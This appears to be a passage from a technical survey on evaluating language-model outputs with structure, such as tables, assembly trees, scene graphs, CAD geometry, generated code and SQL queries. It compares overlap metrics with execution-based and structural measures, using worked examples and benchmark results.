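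Matching cells fails when a correct table has a different layout from the reference. One table might have a row for each company and a column for each quarter, while another has a row for every combination of company and quarter. They contain the same facts, but few cells have a counterpart with the same headers. Layouts often differ when a model designs the table itself, for example to summarise an article.

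Deng, Chan and colleagues (2025) review two solutions in *Structuring the Unstructured*. The first breaks both tables into short statements, such as "Acme's revenue in the second quarter was 340 million dollars". A language model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another then checks each table's statements against the other's, which gives precision and recall. Layout doesn't affect the comparison, because tables with the same facts produce the same statements.

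In the second solution, one model uses the source text to write questions, such as "What was Acme's revenue in the second quarter?", and their answers. Another model then tries to answer the questions using only the table. If the answers agree, the table has preserved that information. This method doesn't need a reference table, which helps when there are many good ways to organise the same text.

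Both methods add new sources of error. The program may turn a cell into the wrong statement, or the second model may misread a correct table. An invented column can also go unnoticed if no question covers it. Deng and colleagues point out that the models need strong reasoning to keep such mistakes from affecting the score. For a table with a fixed schema, comparing cells takes less computation and is more reliable.

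### Where overlap still has a use

Overlap metrics are still common in this field, and some evidence supports them. Deng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ROUGE-L agreed with human ratings better than other simple measures did, including exact match, character edit distance and chrF. Exact match on a whole table is nearly useless when almost no output is perfect, but ROUGE-L can still distinguish a good attempt from a very bad one.

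Even the best simple measures can be poor. Deng and colleagues had three people rate generated tables, graphs and charts for faithfulness (whether the content is accurate and complete) and coherence (whether the structure is consistent and clear). For tables, ROUGE-L had a correlation of more than 0.5 with coherence but only 0.267 with faithfulness. BERTScore did no better on faithfulness, at 0.238. A high ROUGE-L score is therefore better evidence that a table is well organised than that its contents are right.

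Overlap makes more sense within a single field, after the program has parsed and aligned the records. Brackets and field names no longer inflate the score, and a value can't get credit for words in a different field. Colakoglu and colleagues use ROUGE-L this way to evaluate a system that reads official declarations about construction products. They check that the JSON is valid, then that it has the expected fields, and then compare the values using exact match, BLEU and ROUGE-L. When documents and requests were both in German, exact match averaged 0.583 and ROUGE-L averaged 0.783.

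The difference between these figures includes harmless rewording, incomplete answers and mistakes, and ROUGE-L can't separate them. Colakoglu and colleagues also apply it to every field, including short codes for which partial credit makes no sense. The European fire classes B-s1,d0 and B-s2,d0 share four of their five tokens, so ROUGE-L would be 0.8, but the second class allows a material to give off more smoke.

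ROUGE is a better fit for long descriptions, such as a product's intended use, because two correct versions will rarely be identical. But "suitable for load-bearing walls" and "not suitable for load-bearing walls" still have a ROUGE-L score of 0.92.

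## Testing spatial relations and the order of steps

A single word can also reverse a spatial relation. If a lamp stands to the left of a sofa and the candidate puts it on the right, only one token is wrong. A correct description, on the other hand, can share few n-grams with the reference, because a writer can start from either object. Suppose the reference is "The lamp is behind the sofa ." and every sentence below describes the room from the same viewpoint:

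| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sofa is behind the lamp . | No | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| The lamp is in front of the sofa . | No | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The sofa is in front of the lamp . | Yes | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The true sentence has the lowest ROUGE-L. BLEU is 0 for all three because none shares four consecutive tokens with the reference.

Reordering whole steps, like swapping long clauses, leaves most n-grams intact. For example, seven 15-token instructions together contain 102 runs of four tokens, and only 18 of these cross a boundary between steps. Shuffling the steps in any order still gives a BLEU score of at least 0.91 against the original and a ROUGE-1 score of 1. ROUGE-L falls further because it depends on order.

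### Sewing instructions as trees

*Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compares what each step joins and ignores the wording. One example is a skirt with three pieces of fabric: an over skirt (A), an under skirt (B) and a waistband (C).

| Step | Made from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sew the side seam of the over skirt to form a circle | A | A₁ |
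| Do the same with the under skirt | B | B₁ |
| Sew the two skirts together at the waist | A₁ and B₁ | AB₁ |
| Sew the ends of the waistband together to form a loop | C | C₁ |
| Sew the waistband to the skirts | AB₁ and C₁ | Finished skirt |

The small number shows how many times a part has a seam that joins it to itself. When two parts come together, the new part keeps the larger of their two numbers. Hemming joins nothing, so it doesn't appear. Together the rows form a tree, with the finished skirt at the top and the three pieces of fabric at the bottom:

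```
Finished skirt
├── AB₁
│   ├── A₁ ── A
│   └── B₁ ── B
└── C₁ ── C
```

The tree leaves out differences in order that don't matter. Someone who closes the waistband before touching the skirts produces exactly the same tree.

Other differences in order change the tree but still lead to a good garment. To make trousers, one can join the two front pieces to each other and the two back pieces to each other, then sew the front to the back, or one can make each leg into a tube and then join the legs. Shirts in the study had an average of 5,017 valid trees, while skirts had 3.6. Because thousands of trees are too many to draw by hand, Geiger and colleagues wrote a short grammar for each garment. Each rule gives one way to make a part from smaller parts, and a program combines the rules to generate every valid tree.

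To build the candidate's tree from its text, a language model first lists the pieces that each step joins. Instructions often refer to a larger piece by naming only one part of it, such as when they say to attach a pocket to the front of a skirt after the front has been joined to other pieces. A program therefore replaces the label of the part with the label of the whole piece.

To compare two trees, the program breaks each one into units. A unit is a part together with the things it was made from, like a row in the table above. The units have to match exactly, and the score is the F1 of the matches. The program does this for every valid tree and keeps the best result:

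Tree score = highest F1 between the candidate's tree and any valid tree

Suppose the candidate leaves out the step of sewing the waistband into a loop but is otherwise correct. Its tree has four units. The first three match, but the last one joins AB₁ to C instead of C₁. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and the score is 0.667.

The text lost two units for one forgotten seam because each part's label depends on the steps before it. Early mistakes therefore lower the score more than late ones. Geiger and colleagues consider this reasonable up to a point, since nobody can follow the later steps with the wrong part. But a text with one early mistake can score about the same as one that is wrong throughout. Tree edit distance, which counts the repairs a nested record needs, would be one way to tell them apart.

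### How well the tree score works

The study used 22 patterns from a fabric shop's website: five each of shirts, dresses, trousers and skirts, and two jumpsuits. GPT-4o wrote instructions for each pattern from a picture and a list of pieces, using eight versions of the prompt, for a total of 176 sets. Geiger and colleagues counted the errors in each set, including wrong, missing and misplaced seams, and divided by the number of steps. They also shuffled the steps of the 22 sets from the simplest prompt and scored them again.

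| Metric | Correlation with errors per step | Average score before shuffling | Average score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.111 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.179 | 0.377 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore | −0.080 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Tree score | −0.599 | 0.512 | 0.272 |

A good metric should have a strongly negative correlation with errors. The correlations for BLEU and BERTScore were too weak to distinguish from zero.

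Some of the tree score's advantage probably comes from having more references. The program compared each candidate with every valid tree, but the other three metrics had only one handwritten text per pattern. A candidate that used a different valid order could therefore lose points on ROUGE-L. Several handwritten texts per pattern would have made the comparison fairer.

The shuffling test is more direct because it changes only the order of the steps. BLEU and BERTScore hardly changed, while the tree score fell by almost half. It stayed above zero because some steps, such as closing the waistband, are correct wherever they appear.

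The tree score did much worse against human ratings. Twenty people with sewing experience each read four sets of instructions and rated every step on five questions and the whole set on two. (The paper reports 110 rated sets, but its statistics fit the 80 that this design would produce.) The tree score had a correlation of 0.23 with ratings of whether a step made sense after the previous one, but only 0.05 with ratings of whether a person could assemble the garment from the instructions, arguably the most important question. BLEU's correlation was −0.18 on both questions.

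Of the seven average ratings, only the one with the correlation of 0.23 had a statistically significant relationship with the tree score. With seven independent questions, at least one such result would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. Geiger and colleagues still see the result as support for their metric, because that question is the closest to what the tree measures. The raters may also have missed errors, since they read the instructions without sewing anything, and a missing seam is easier to notice with fabric in hand. Having people make the garments would settle the matter, but it would take far longer.

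The method also has practical limits. The instructions must name every piece by its label and describe no more than one seam per step, so it can't score ordinary sewing instructions as they are. The tree records which pieces a seam joins but not which edges, so instructions that sew a sleeve to the bottom of a shirt instead of the armhole could get full marks. The numbering of parts can go wrong too. Both ways of making trousers need five seams and produce the same trousers, but one produces a part with the number 2 and the other a part with the number 1. Geiger and colleagues think the approach could work for furniture or for building in Minecraft, but they haven't tested it there.

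### Scenes as graphs

A description of a room has no steps, so a graph suits it better than an assembly tree. Each object is a node, and each relation between two objects is an edge. Suppose a kitchen has a cup in a cabinet, an apple in a fridge and a knife in a drawer. The reference graph has six nodes and three edges. If a model puts the apple in the cabinet and the cup in the fridge, all six nodes are still right, so node F1 is 1. Only the edge for the knife is right, so edge F1 is 1/3.

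Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, used this kind of scoring in eight languages. They generated descriptions of 100 simulated homes and asked 13 models questions about them. In the tasks at the highest level, the model had to output a graph of the home in JSON. Here are the results of four models in English:

| Model | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 88.2% |
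| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 53.1% |

All 13 models had a higher node F1 than edge F1, which is unsurprising because an edge can only be right if both of its objects are right. The size of the gap is more informative. Llama and Qwen were almost equally good at listing the objects, but Qwen was much better at locating them.

Pan and colleagues also combine the results into one score, which hides some of this difference:

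Score = 0.05 × valid JSON + 0.05 × valid schema + 0.20 × node F1 + 0.55 × edge F1 + 0.15 × relation accuracy

Relation accuracy is the share of the candidate's edges with the right relation type. In these graphs the only correct type is containment, so the type is easy to get right. The kitchen with the apple and cup swapped would score 0.63, even though two of its three objects are in the wrong place. The study therefore also reports a strict pass rate, which requires an edge F1 of at least 0.85 and a high overall score. On graphs of a home after an imagined change, Qwen2.5-7B had an average graph F1 of 80.1 percent but passed only 46.7 percent of the time.

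The graphs record only containment, so comparing them doesn't test "left of" or "behind". If those relations were added, "the lamp is behind the sofa" and "the sofa is in front of the lamp" would be different edges for the same fact, so a program would have to convert one form into the other before comparing them.

### Left from whose point of view?

That conversion works only if both sentences use the same frame of reference, the viewpoint that gives a direction its meaning. Pan and colleagues distinguish three frames, in which a cup can be "to my left" (relative to the viewer), "to the north" (absolute) or "in front of the toaster" (intrinsic, because the toaster has its own front).

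*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of frame of reference changes the answer. A cat is to the right of a dog, and the dog is facing the camera. The cat appears on the right of the picture if "right" means the viewer's right, but on the left if it means the dog's right. (The paper's explanation mistakenly swaps these two answers.) If the writer meant the dog's right, a scorer that assumes the viewer's frame would mark a correct picture wrong.

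Premsri and Kordjamshidi convert every spatial relation to the camera's view before checking a generated picture. When a sentence is ambiguous, they accept any answer that fits one of its valid meanings.

This is fair to the model, but it lets a model pass the ambiguous questions without any spatial reasoning, by repeating the direction word from the sentence. "Right" is correct under the viewer's frame if the question asks for the camera's view, and under the dog's frame if it asks for the dog's view. Qwen2-72B's answers fit this pattern. With objects such as cows, which have a front but can't contain anything, it used the viewer's frame about 97 percent of the time for questions about the camera's view, and switched to the object's frame about 91 percent of the time for questions about the object's own view. Sentences that state the frame, such as "to the right of the dog from the dog's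 perspective", are a better test because only one answer is correct.

Switching frames is also hard for models. In Pan and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.2 percent on simple facts about objects in English but 26.4 percent on tasks about viewpoints and directions. GPT-4o scored 32.4 percent on the viewpoint tasks.

The human results make these figures harder to interpret. At least three native speakers of each language tried a sample of the viewpoint tasks without taking notes, and the score was 0 percent in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human working memory. The sample also leaned towards hard questions, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Still, a score of zero is odd because some questions only needed a yes or no. The wording and answer key need checking before anyone can conclude much about models from their scores.

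### Comparing positions and shapes

Many outputs give positions as coordinates rather than in words like "left". *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls coordinates quantitative information and such words qualitative. With coordinates, a program can measure how far off a position is.

The usual measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU):

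IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers)

Take two squares with sides of 10, one of them shifted sideways by 5. They share an area of 5 × 10 = 50. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so IoU is 50/150, or 1/3. Here are some other shifts:

| Sideways shift | IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 |

If a layout lists each box as a horizontal position, a vertical position, a width and a height, every shift in the table changes just one number, so BLEU and ROUGE would penalise all the shifts equally. IoU distinguishes small shifts from large ones, but it can't distinguish two boxes that just touch from two boxes at opposite ends of a page. The distance between their centres would show that difference.

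*Text-to-Code Generation for Modular Building Layouts in Building Information Modeling* (2025) reports both kinds of score for code that describes buildings: the F1 of individual arguments in the code and the IoU of rooms and other components. The argument score helps find the faulty line, and IoU shows how much the fault affects the building.

The same formula works for solid objects, with volume instead of area. This is useful for computer-aided design (CAD), where language models write programs that build machine parts. The evaluator can run the program and compare the resulting part with the reference part.

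Chamfer distance compares the surfaces of two objects. The program places points across both surfaces. For each point, it finds the nearest point on the other surface and squares the distance between them. It averages the squared distances in each direction, then combines the two averages. A lower result is better. Unlike IoU, Chamfer distance keeps growing as the objects move apart.

*FllumaOne* (Zhan, 2026) reports both text similarity and geometric measures for the same model output. Zhan trained a small language model to write CAD programs from descriptions and tested it on 10,000 parts at four levels, from simple shapes to complicated mechanical parts. The text measure is the share of matching characters in the candidate and reference programs. It differs from BLEU and ROUGE but has the same basic weakness.

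| Level | Text similarity | Programs that produce a valid part | Median Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 83.1% | 100% | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 99.1% | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 86.8% | 99.6% | 0.0013 |
| 4 (most complex) | 91.2% | 98.2% | 0.0020 |

The programs for the most complex parts look most like their references, but they produce the lowest share of valid parts and have the highest median distance. Zhan explains that these programs follow a regular pattern and therefore share much of their text. Another text measure, the F1 score for operation names, was at least 99.9 percent on every level. It excludes the numbers in the program, so a misplaced hole doesn't affect it.

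The small differences in Chamfer distance call for some caution. Two random sets of points from the same surface don't coincide, so even a perfect copy can have a distance above zero. With the 2,048 points per part that Zhan used, sampling alone could produce a distance of around 0.001. Parts with more surface area would also have larger distances. The lower share of valid parts is firmer evidence, although the table compares groups of parts rather than individual programs.

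### What geometric scores miss

A part can have nearly the right shape and still be useless. Suppose a metal plate measures 100 by 100 by 10 millimetres and should have four screw holes 5 millimetres wide. If the model leaves out the holes, IoU is still 0.992. Chamfer distance would also change little, because the walls of the holes make up less than 3 percent of the surface. *Arko-T* (2026) warns that both measures can give good scores when individual features are missing, and adds a manual check of the features.

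A program can detect the missing holes with the Euler characteristic, a number that depends on how a surface is connected. For a single closed surface, it is 2 minus twice the number of holes that go all the way through, so it is −6 for the correct plate and 2 for the plate without holes. The number doesn't depend on where the holes are, so it works best alongside IoU. *CAD-WAM* (2026) reports both measures and Chamfer distance in a comparison of specialised CAD systems with four general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its own system had a mean Chamfer distance of 1.14, and the best general-purpose model had 1.75.

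Size can also have no effect on the score, because many evaluations scale each part to a standard size before comparing shapes. A cube with sides of 20 millimetres then matches one with sides of 10 millimetres exactly, and IoU is 1. Without scaling, and with the cubes centred on the same point, IoU would be 1/8. *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) therefore adds checks on the original coordinates, including whether the dimensions are within 5 percent of the reference and the volume within 10 percent.

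Whether to penalize a wrong orientation is a similar choice. *CAD-Coder* (2025) tries several alignments of the generated and reference parts and keeps the highest IoU. This makes sense for a loose bracket, which the user can turn around, but not for a part that has to fit into an existing machine.

As with invalid JSON records, leaving out failed programs can inflate the average. *ReliCAD* (2026) leaves them out but warns readers to check the share of valid parts too. *CADBench* (2026) counts them as zero for IoU, but not for Chamfer distance, which has no worst possible value to assign. *Text-to-CadQuery* calculates Chamfer distance only for parts that every model built, so the models are compared on the same parts, but the hardest ones may be excluded.

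Geometric scores also depend on having one right answer. If a user asks for a stronger shelf bracket, a designer could make it thicker or add a rib. *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) points out that IoU can be too strict for such requests, and uses a language model to judge pictures of the part before and after the change.

Sometimes a program can check the user's requirements directly instead. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures how much the rooms of a generated floor plan overlap and how well their sizes match the request. It also turns the plan back into a diagram of connected rooms and counts the changes needed to match the diagram the user supplied. None of these checks needs a reference floor plan, so a good design doesn't lose points for differing from one. But a plan could pass all of them with a bedroom one metre wide.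 Volunteers in the study also compared generated plans with real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair.

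## Running generated code and database queries

The CAD evaluations run a program and then measure the part it builds. For most other code, evaluators check functional correctness, or whether the program does what the task requires. Text overlap doesn't measure this well. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n shares almost no tokens with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2, but both give the same total.

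Changing a single operator can also change what a program does. Suppose a shop takes 10 dollars off every order of 100 dollars or more, and the reference code is `if total >= 100: total = total - 10`.

| Candidate | Same behaviour? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if total > 100: total = total - 10` | No, an order of exactly 100 dollars gets no discount | 0.707 | 0.9 |
| `total -= 10 * (total >= 100)` | Yes | 0 | 0.53 |

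The second candidate works because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0.

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. No method can decide this for every pair of programs, so evaluators run them on a limited number of inputs and compare the outputs.

### BLEU against test results

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. When they also used BLEU to compare Codex's programs with the reference solutions, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. In their plots for four randomly chosen problems, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*,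 found a similar overlap for code that describes electronic circuits, though they show it for only two problems.

*Beyond BLEU: A Semantic Evaluation Method for Code Translation* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, May 2026) measured how strong the relationship is for decompilers, which translate machine code back into a higher-level language. The researchers used Csmith to generate 1,024 random C programs, each of which calculates a checksum from its intermediate results. They compiled every program twice, once without optimisation and once with strong optimisation, and gave the machine code to LLM Compiler, a language model from Meta. They then compiled and ran the model's translation, and counted it as correct if it produced the original checksum.

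| Outcome | Without optimisation | With optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation doesn't compile | 458 | 105 |
| Crashes or never finishes | 26 | 12 |
| Runs but gives the wrong checksum | 202 | 264 |
| Gives the right checksum | 338 | 643 |

(The paper's table seems to swap the two columns in the first and third rows. In the order given here, each column adds up to 1,024.) Two conventional decompilers produced no correct translations.

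To calculate BLEU, Näumann and colleagues compared the original machine code with the machine code of the recompiled translation, both in readable form. Translations that didn't compile therefore have no score. For the rest, these are the average scores and their correlation with passing the checksum test:

| Code | Metric | Average if right | Average if wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
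| Not optimised | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Not optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Optimised | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Programs with a BLEU score above 0.9 frequently failed the test, and programs below 0.7 often passed. A high-scoring program can fail if, for example, the decompiler translates an instruction that calculates a memory address as one that reads what is stored there. The text hardly changes, but the program works with a different value.

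Näumann and colleagues call the correlation with BLEU negligible, which is fair for most of these figures. The correlation of 0.35 is real, but much too weak to judge a single program by. The exact correlations may not carry over to other tasks, because the study covers one language model in one run and uses random C programs, which look very different from code people write.

### CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU, which had the highest of those correlations, is an attempt to adapt BLEU to code. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted average of four scores:

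- ordinary BLEU;
- a match of single tokens in which keywords of the programming language, such as "return" or "int", count five times as much as other tokens;
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that the candidate contains, where the syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest, and the comparison ignores variable names;
- the share of the reference's data-flow links that the candidate contains, where each link records which variable a value comes from.

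The data-flow score catches some errors that the other three miss. In one example, a function that should calculate an average returns the variable x instead of y. The BLEU score is 95 out of 100 and the syntax trees are identical, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from the wrong variable.

Ren and colleagues also work through two short programs, using equal weights. The first lacks a closing brace and uses an undefined variable. The second is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable's name.

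| Score (out of 100) | Program that can't compile | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Weighted tokens | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| Syntax tree | 61.9 | 100 |
| Data flow | 66.7 | 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 69.7 | 88.0 |

CodeBLEU separates the two programs clearly better than BLEU, which scores them almost the same. But CodeBLEU still gives almost 70 points to the program that can't run and takes 12 points off the perfect one.

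The evidence for CodeBLEU comes from ten programmers, who rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5. These are the correlations between each system's score and its average rating:

| Task | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translating Java into C# | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Fixing bugs | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

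These high correlations are based on only three or four systems per task, and BLEU's original validation also used very few. The bug-fixing results also show that a high correlation is little help in judging individual programs. All three systems had BLEU scores above 90, but their average ratings were between 1.4 and 2.0. A function with a bug usually differs from the corrected version by a few tokens, so even a failed repair is very similar to the reference.

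A larger comparison was less favourable. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six metrics with developers' ratings of how helpful generated code was. It added artificial systems to the comparison by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. For short Python solutions, no metric reliably identified which of two systems developers preferred if the scores were less than 5 points apart. For classes describing cards in a computer game, where most of the code is the same every time, the threshold was 2 points. ChrF and ROUGE-L did better than the metric designed for code, and better than the rest, although neither uses any information about programming.

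CodeBLEU also can't establish how a program behaves, even with better weights. In the discount example, the new total comes from the old total whichever operator the program uses, so the data flow is the same. The correct one-line version, however, loses points because its syntax tree is different. *CONCUR* (2026) found the same problem in concurrent programs. Correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, but some incorrect ones scored higher, and two models with very low pass rates still averaged between 0.47 and 0.50. Researchers therefore tend to use CodeBLEU as a secondary metric. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026), for instance, reports it alongside the share of translations that pass every test.

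### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. For the discount, one test might check that an order of 150 dollars becomes 140, and another that an order of 50 dollars stays the same. In benchmarks such as HumanEval, a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues argue that this is the most natural measure because programmers judge code the same way. Testing takes more work than comparing text, because someone has to write the tests and the evaluator needs an isolated environment in case the generated code is harmful.

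Language models can produce a different program each time, which raises the question of how many attempts to allow. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. An evaluator could generate exactly k programs for each problem and check whether any of them works, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

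pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the probability that all k are wrong. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs are correct. For k = 1, 7 of the 10 possible selections are wrong, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

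A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, would give 0.832. It treats the five programs as if each went back into the pool before the next draw, so the same wrong program could come up twice. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased. Their own formula is correct on average, but its estimates can still vary a lot if n is small. They used 200 programs per problem, and *VerilogEval* also warns that n has to be large enough.

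A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which program works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed for 77.5 percent of the problems. But when Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average probability per token for each problem, only 44.5 percent passed. A user without tests can expect a result closer to 44.5 percent than to 77.5. Current models do far better on such problems, but generating a correct program is still different from identifying it.

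### Tests that miss the mistake

Passing every test shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. The wrong discount program gives the right answer for orders of 50, 99, 101 and 150 dollars, and only a test with exactly 100 dollars reveals the error. Even adding 1,000 tests with random whole-dollar orders from 1 to 10,000 gives only about a 10 percent chance of including 100. A person who reads the task would choose 100 immediately because the rule changes there.

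*VerilogEval* uses both kinds of test. Each problem has important input patterns chosen by hand, plus random patterns that run for a few hundred to several thousand steps. Some circuits are small enough to test completely, such as one that reverses the order of eight bits and has only 256 possible inputs.

Programs that do several things at once are harder to test, because the result can depend on which part finishes first. A faulty program may pass a test a hundred times and fail the next. *CONCUR* therefore uses Java PathFinder, a tool that explores different orders in which the steps could run.

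Random tests also need correct answers to compare against. *VerilogEval* gets them from a reference circuit, and Csmith programs provide their own checksums. If the reference is wrong, a thousand tests can all repeat the mistake. Wrong references have been a serious problem for database queries.

### From exact match to execution accuracy

A text-to-SQL system turns a question such as "Who are the active employees in sales?" into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. Suppose the reference query is `SELECT name FROM Employees WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1`.

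| Candidate | Right? | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two conditions in reverse order | Yes | 0.533 | 0 |
| 'Legal' instead of 'Sales' | No | 0.735 | 0 |
| Second condition missing | No | 0.607 | 0 |

The order of the conditions doesn't affect the result, but BLEU ranks the correct query last and exact match rejects all three. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a looser version of exact match that treats the parts of each clause as an unordered set. It would accept the first query, but the version in Spider, a widely used benchmark, also ignores the values in the conditions, so it would accept the query for the legal department too. It would also reject equivalent queries with a different structure, such as one that joins two tables instead of looking up values in one and then searching the other.

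Execution accuracy avoids these problems by running both queries on a database:

Execution accuracy = (generated queries that return the same result as the reference) / (all generated queries)

It has become the standard measure, but it can accept a wrong query by coincidence. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, give an example in which the user asks for everyone in sales who earns more than 50,000 dollars. The generated query selects the sales department but leaves out the condition on salary. Suppose the test database contains these employees:

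| Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | 62,000 |
| Ben | Sales | 58,000 |
| Cara | IT | 45,000 |

Both queries return Ana and Ben, so the wrong one passes. Databases with few matching rows are especially risky, because many unrelated wrong queries return an empty result, which counts as correct if the reference result is empty too.

Execution accuracy can also reject a good query. A strict comparison fails a query that names a column "TotalOrders" instead of "OrderCount", or that returns rows in a different order when the user didn't ask for a particular one. To account for speed, which execution accuracy ignores, Dave and colleagues describe the valid efficiency score. It weights each correct answer by the square root of the ratio of the reference query's running time to the candidate's, so a correct query that takes four times as long as the reference gets 0.5.

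Comparing results hardly works for some newer kinds of query. Some databases can call a language model inside a query, for example to find reviews that sound angry, and the answer may change from one run to the next. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) found that execution accuracy accepted only 36 percent of correct queries of this kind on one database system and 25 percent on another. Streaming queries, which run on data that keeps arriving, have no final result to compare, so *FlinkEval* (2026) evaluates them with a panel of three language models instead of reporting execution accuracy.

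### Richer databases

Better test data can expose coincidental matches. If the table also had a sales employee who earned 41,000 dollars, the query without the salary condition would return an extra name and fail. Test-suite accuracy runs each query on several databases with the same structure but different contents, and the query's results have to match the reference on every one. A coincidence is still possible but much less likely. However, someone has to create databases that cover the right special cases.

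Test data has to include rows that make a wrong query return a wrong answer, as a case from BIRD shows. BIRD is a benchmark with 95 databases from fields such as sport, finance and healthcare. One of its questions is which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them as text can pick the wrong driver, because "11:00" comes before "2:05" alphabetically. The original data didn't expose this error, so Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes. With that row added, only a query that converts the text to a number gives the right answer.

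They had to add such rows for 6 of 100 questions. This had little effect on the systems' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.95 before and after. So coincidental matches are a real weakness, but in this sample they weren't the main reason rankings were unreliable.

### Language models that compare queries

Another option is to use a language model to judge whether the two queries mean the same thing. Zeng and colleagues built a system that first standardises the queries' format and checks for simple text matches. If there are none, it runs GPT-4 several times and uses the majority answer. They tested it on queries for Microsoft's business software. The percentages they report for GPT-4 correspond to accepting 42 of the 47 equivalent pairs and rejecting 9 of the 11 others.

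They then tried to improve the system. One change rewrites nested queries in a simpler form. Another asks the model to imagine a small database, work out what both queries would return, and then change the data to look for a difference. This is much like test-suite accuracy, except that the model only imagines running the queries. On 160 artificial pairs, half of them equivalent, the results were mixed:

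| System | Equivalent pairs accepted | Different pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.25% | 90% |
| With both changes | 95% | 83.75% |

The new version is far better at recognising a correct query in an unfamiliar form, but it accepts 13 of the 80 wrong queries instead of 8. Zeng and colleagues argue that for business software, rejecting a useful query can be worse than accepting one with a minor flaw. That may hold for someone exploring data, who will probably ask again anyway, but it is less convincing if the result goes straight into a financial report.

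The models in that study are now old, and some later results are better. *AgentNLQ* (2026) reports more than 97 percent agreement between GPT-4o and human evaluators, who judged the queries by their results. But some papers use such a check without validating it. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about crime in Chicago. Its results matched the reference 73.5 percent of the time, and a language model judged another 12 percent to be equivalent, which brought the reported accuracy to 85.5 percent. The paper gives both figures and states that nobody checked the additional 12 percent by hand.

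### Errors in the reference queries

All these methods assume that the reference query is right. In January 2026, Jin and colleagues published an audit of two well-known benchmarks. For each question, a language model ran small queries on the database and wrote a report on possible errors. Human experts checked every report that claimed an error, then searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same database. They found errors in 52.8 percent of the questions (263 of 498) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8 percent (76 of 121) of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have a public reference query.

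| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the database | 152 | 44 |
| The query relies on wrong background knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Some questions have more than one kind of error. One question is about grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. Another is about the weather near a certain place, but the query swaps latitude and longitude. For seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, an answer passes only if the query also removes quotation marks from the data, even though this requirement isn't in the question.

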